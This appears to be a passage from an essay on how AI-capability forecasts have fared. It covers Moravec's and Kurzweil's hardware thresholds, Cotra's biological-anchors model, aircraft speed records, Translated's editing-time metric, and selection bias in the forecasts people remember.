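Moravec's link from hardware to intelligence is harder to grade than his hardware forecast because it is ambiguous. In an exchange published as Moravec and Hanson (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether AI progress depends on the computer that a typical researcher has or on the most powerful one that any researcher can use. The largest supercomputers passed 100 trillion calculations a second in 2005. If progress depended on those, human-level AI should have arrived at about that time, and it didn't. If progress depends on typical researchers' machines, human-level AI should arrive in the 2020s.

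Moravec's date may therefore prove accurate, but today's AI did not come about as he described. A few companies train the leading systems in very large data centres, and his threshold covers only the computing needed to run a mind, not to train one. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A machine running at Moravec's threshold of 100 trillion operations per second would need more than 6,000 years to complete them.

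Chess shows how much the required hardware can depend on the task. By Moravec's own measure, chess machines reached champion level with about one thirtieth of the brain's computing power. A forecaster who expected champion-level chess only when hardware matched the brain would have predicted it five doublings too late, or about seven years at 18 months per doubling.

Kurzweil's capability forecast is not due yet. *The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps his old date of 2029 for human-level AI. That date once seemed extreme, but some of the AI Futures Project's latest dates are earlier. If Kurzweil proves right, he will have been right despite missing an earlier prediction. The $1,000 computer he expected to come first did not appear on time, and companies made up for that by spending far more than $1,000.

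### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, which she wrote at Open Philanthropy, dealt with the missing cost of training. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when somebody could afford it. Her main formula, which *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* quotes, is

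training computation ≈ F · H · K · P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, meaning the amount of thinking a person does in one second. Cotra based it on estimates of the brain's computation. P is the number of adjustable values in the model, and K and α determine how many training examples a model of that size needs. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must work through before it gets one useful piece of feedback.

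Suppose F is 10¹⁵ and the model needs 10¹³ examples. If it gets feedback every second, as a model does when it predicts the next word, training takes 10²⁸ operations. If it must work for a million seconds (about 12 days) before getting feedback, training takes 10³⁴ operations. If the computation a company can afford triples every year, the slower feedback delays the date by nearly 13 years.

Cotra didn't know which value of H was right, so she treated short, medium and long ranges as three separate hypotheses. Three more hypotheses based the amount of training on other biological quantities: the computation a brain does during childhood, the computation done by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, and the size of the human genome. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, she gave the six hypotheses weights that added up to 90% and kept the other 10% for the possibility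 that all six were far too low. She then projected algorithmic progress, chip prices and spending, and calculated for each year the probability that the largest affordable training run would be enough. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough, and that training such a system might not need long horizons. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that the 2050s no longer look plausible and that most current estimates lie between the late 2020s and the 2040s. It says the report correctly expected larger training runs to keep producing better AI. The main mistake it identifies is in the trend, because an analysis using data from 2020 to 2025 found that Cotra had underestimated how fast effective compute grows each year. Effective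 compute combines spending, chip prices, the length of training runs and better algorithms.

Nobody can check her threshold yet, because no system has clearly met her definition. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* called the method the best one available, but recommended it to sceptics as a way of "bounding, not pinpointing" the date.

Cotra's "horizon" and METR's affect forecasts in opposite directions. A long effective horizon, in Cotra's sense, means that training takes more compute and transformative AI arrives later, while a long time horizon in METR's sense means that an existing system can already do long tasks, which points to an earlier arrival. The two lengths can also differ greatly in the same system. Companies first train language models to predict the next word, with an effective horizon of about a second, and later train them on longer problems. The best of these systems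 now complete tasks that take people a week.

### Aircraft speed

Cotra's trend was too slow because companies began spending much more on AI. Aircraft speed is an older example of a trend that changed pace, first speeding up and then slowing down.

In 1947 a Lockheed P-80R jet set a speed record of 623.8 miles an hour. It beat the previous record by only 7.8 miles an hour, and it needed half its engine's power for the last 70 miles an hour. Time's *At the Barrier* quoted Lockheed's designer, Clarence Johnson, as saying that above this speed "the drag curve is almost vertical", so no amount of extra power would make the plane much faster.

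Johnson was right about the P-80R, but engineers soon designed aircraft with shapes and engines suited to supersonic flight. According to Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*, test pilots first passed twice the speed of sound in 1953 and three times in 1956. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the official record rose by an average of 16 miles an hour a year until the British Fairey Delta 2 broke it in 1956. That flight raised the record by as much as 19 years at the earlier rate would have. From then until 1965, the record rose by 129 miles an hour a year.

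Extending the slow rate from 1947 gives a record of about 910 miles an hour for 1965, but the actual record was 2,070. Extending the fast rate from 1965 gives about 3,490 for 1976, but the actual record was 2,193, which still stands. Johnson's own team at Lockheed built the aircraft that set both records.

These figures are what a straight line would have predicted, and perhaps nobody published them as forecasts. Johnson's judgement is documented, but he gave no date and based it on the physics of one design. Aircraft speed is therefore a weaker case than the others, but it does show that a forecaster can go wrong first by assuming that one design's limits apply to all designs, and then by assuming that a burst of progress will last. Engineers could have built still faster aircraft, but heat and cost rose steeply with speed, and few customers needed to go faster.

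### Seconds per translated word

Like METR, the translation company Translated measures AI progress in human time, but it times people correcting a machine's work. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* defines "Time to Edit" as the time per word that a professional spends checking and correcting a machine translation. The average fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds at the end of 2022, according to The Next Web (2023).

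Translated's threshold is one second per word, which MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gives as the time a professional takes to read a translation that needs no changes. MultiLingual also reports that the chief executive, Marco Trombetti, describes the threshold as the point where correcting a machine's translation takes no longer than correcting another professional's. In December 2022, Translated predicted that machine translation would reach the threshold in about six years, around the end of 2028.

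That date is still two years away. The forecast has a strong basis in some ways, because it uses more than two billion edited suggestions from ordinary paid work and counts the time people spend checking, which METR's horizons leave out. But Translated sells machine translation and published the forecast itself, and its data cover only certain languages and subjects.

The date also depends on the shape of the curve. Translated fitted a nearly straight line, with editing time falling by 0.2 seconds a year. That line would reach zero in about 2033, but editors need some time to read the text, so the decline has to slow at some point. If editing time instead fell by a constant percentage each year, it would pass one second in about 2032, about four years later than on the straight line. Both curves fit the data from 2015 to 2022.

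Crossing the threshold wouldn't make translators unnecessary either. A professional would still read every word, just as editors read translations by other people. Forecasters can use the measure to predict when a machine's draft will be as good a starting point as a colleague's, but they need other evidence to predict when customers will stop paying someone to check it.

### Which part of the forecast failed

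The largest documented error in Cotra's forecast and both errors in forecasting aircraft speed came from assuming that a trend would continue at the same pace. In each case the pace changed because people changed how much they spent or what they were trying to build, which could not be predicted from the earlier data. Chess ratings rose at a steady pace for forty years, but Deep Blue's designers still expected their own machine five years too soon.

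The threshold was most uncertain when forecasters based it on the brain's computing power. Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates differed 200-fold, enough to shift a forecast by more than a decade, and better data on computer prices could not have settled the disagreement. Forecasters could measure the threshold directly in chess, by rating the champion, and in translation, by timing people as they read a finished translation.

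The link between trend and capability was strong when the two were nearly the same thing, as with chess ratings and winning at chess. It was weaker when forecasters started from an input such as computing speed. Faster hardware helped produce better chess programs and better AI, but the improvement from each doubling of speed changed, and forecasters needed to know it to set a date.

Time horizons measure what AI systems can do, so they are a more direct measure than computing power. They are less direct than a chess rating, because they measure performance on METR's tasks rather than on the job that forecasters want to predict.

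### Why the remembered cases mislead

These cases don't show how often such forecasts succeed, because people remember some forecasts much better than others. Deep Blue's win drew attention to the old chess predictions, while few people revisit predictions about measures that stalled. The Christian Science Monitor's article, for example, supported its claim that Kurzweil had a "proven track record" with a list of successes from his 1990 book, including the prediction that a computer would beat the chess champion by 1998.

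When many people make predictions, some will also be accurate by chance. If 20 forecasters each pick a year at random from a 50-year period that includes the right one, the probability that at least one is within a year of the truth is about 70%. Kurzweil's date for chess is better evidence than a lucky guess, because he got it from a stated rate and Levy's earlier graph gave a similar answer. But both men used the same rising ratings, so their forecasts are closer to one success than to two.

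Levy's 1997 review partly avoids this problem by measuring how far off two decades of chess predictions were. A similar review of every field would have to include those where the trend stopped before reaching anyone's threshold.
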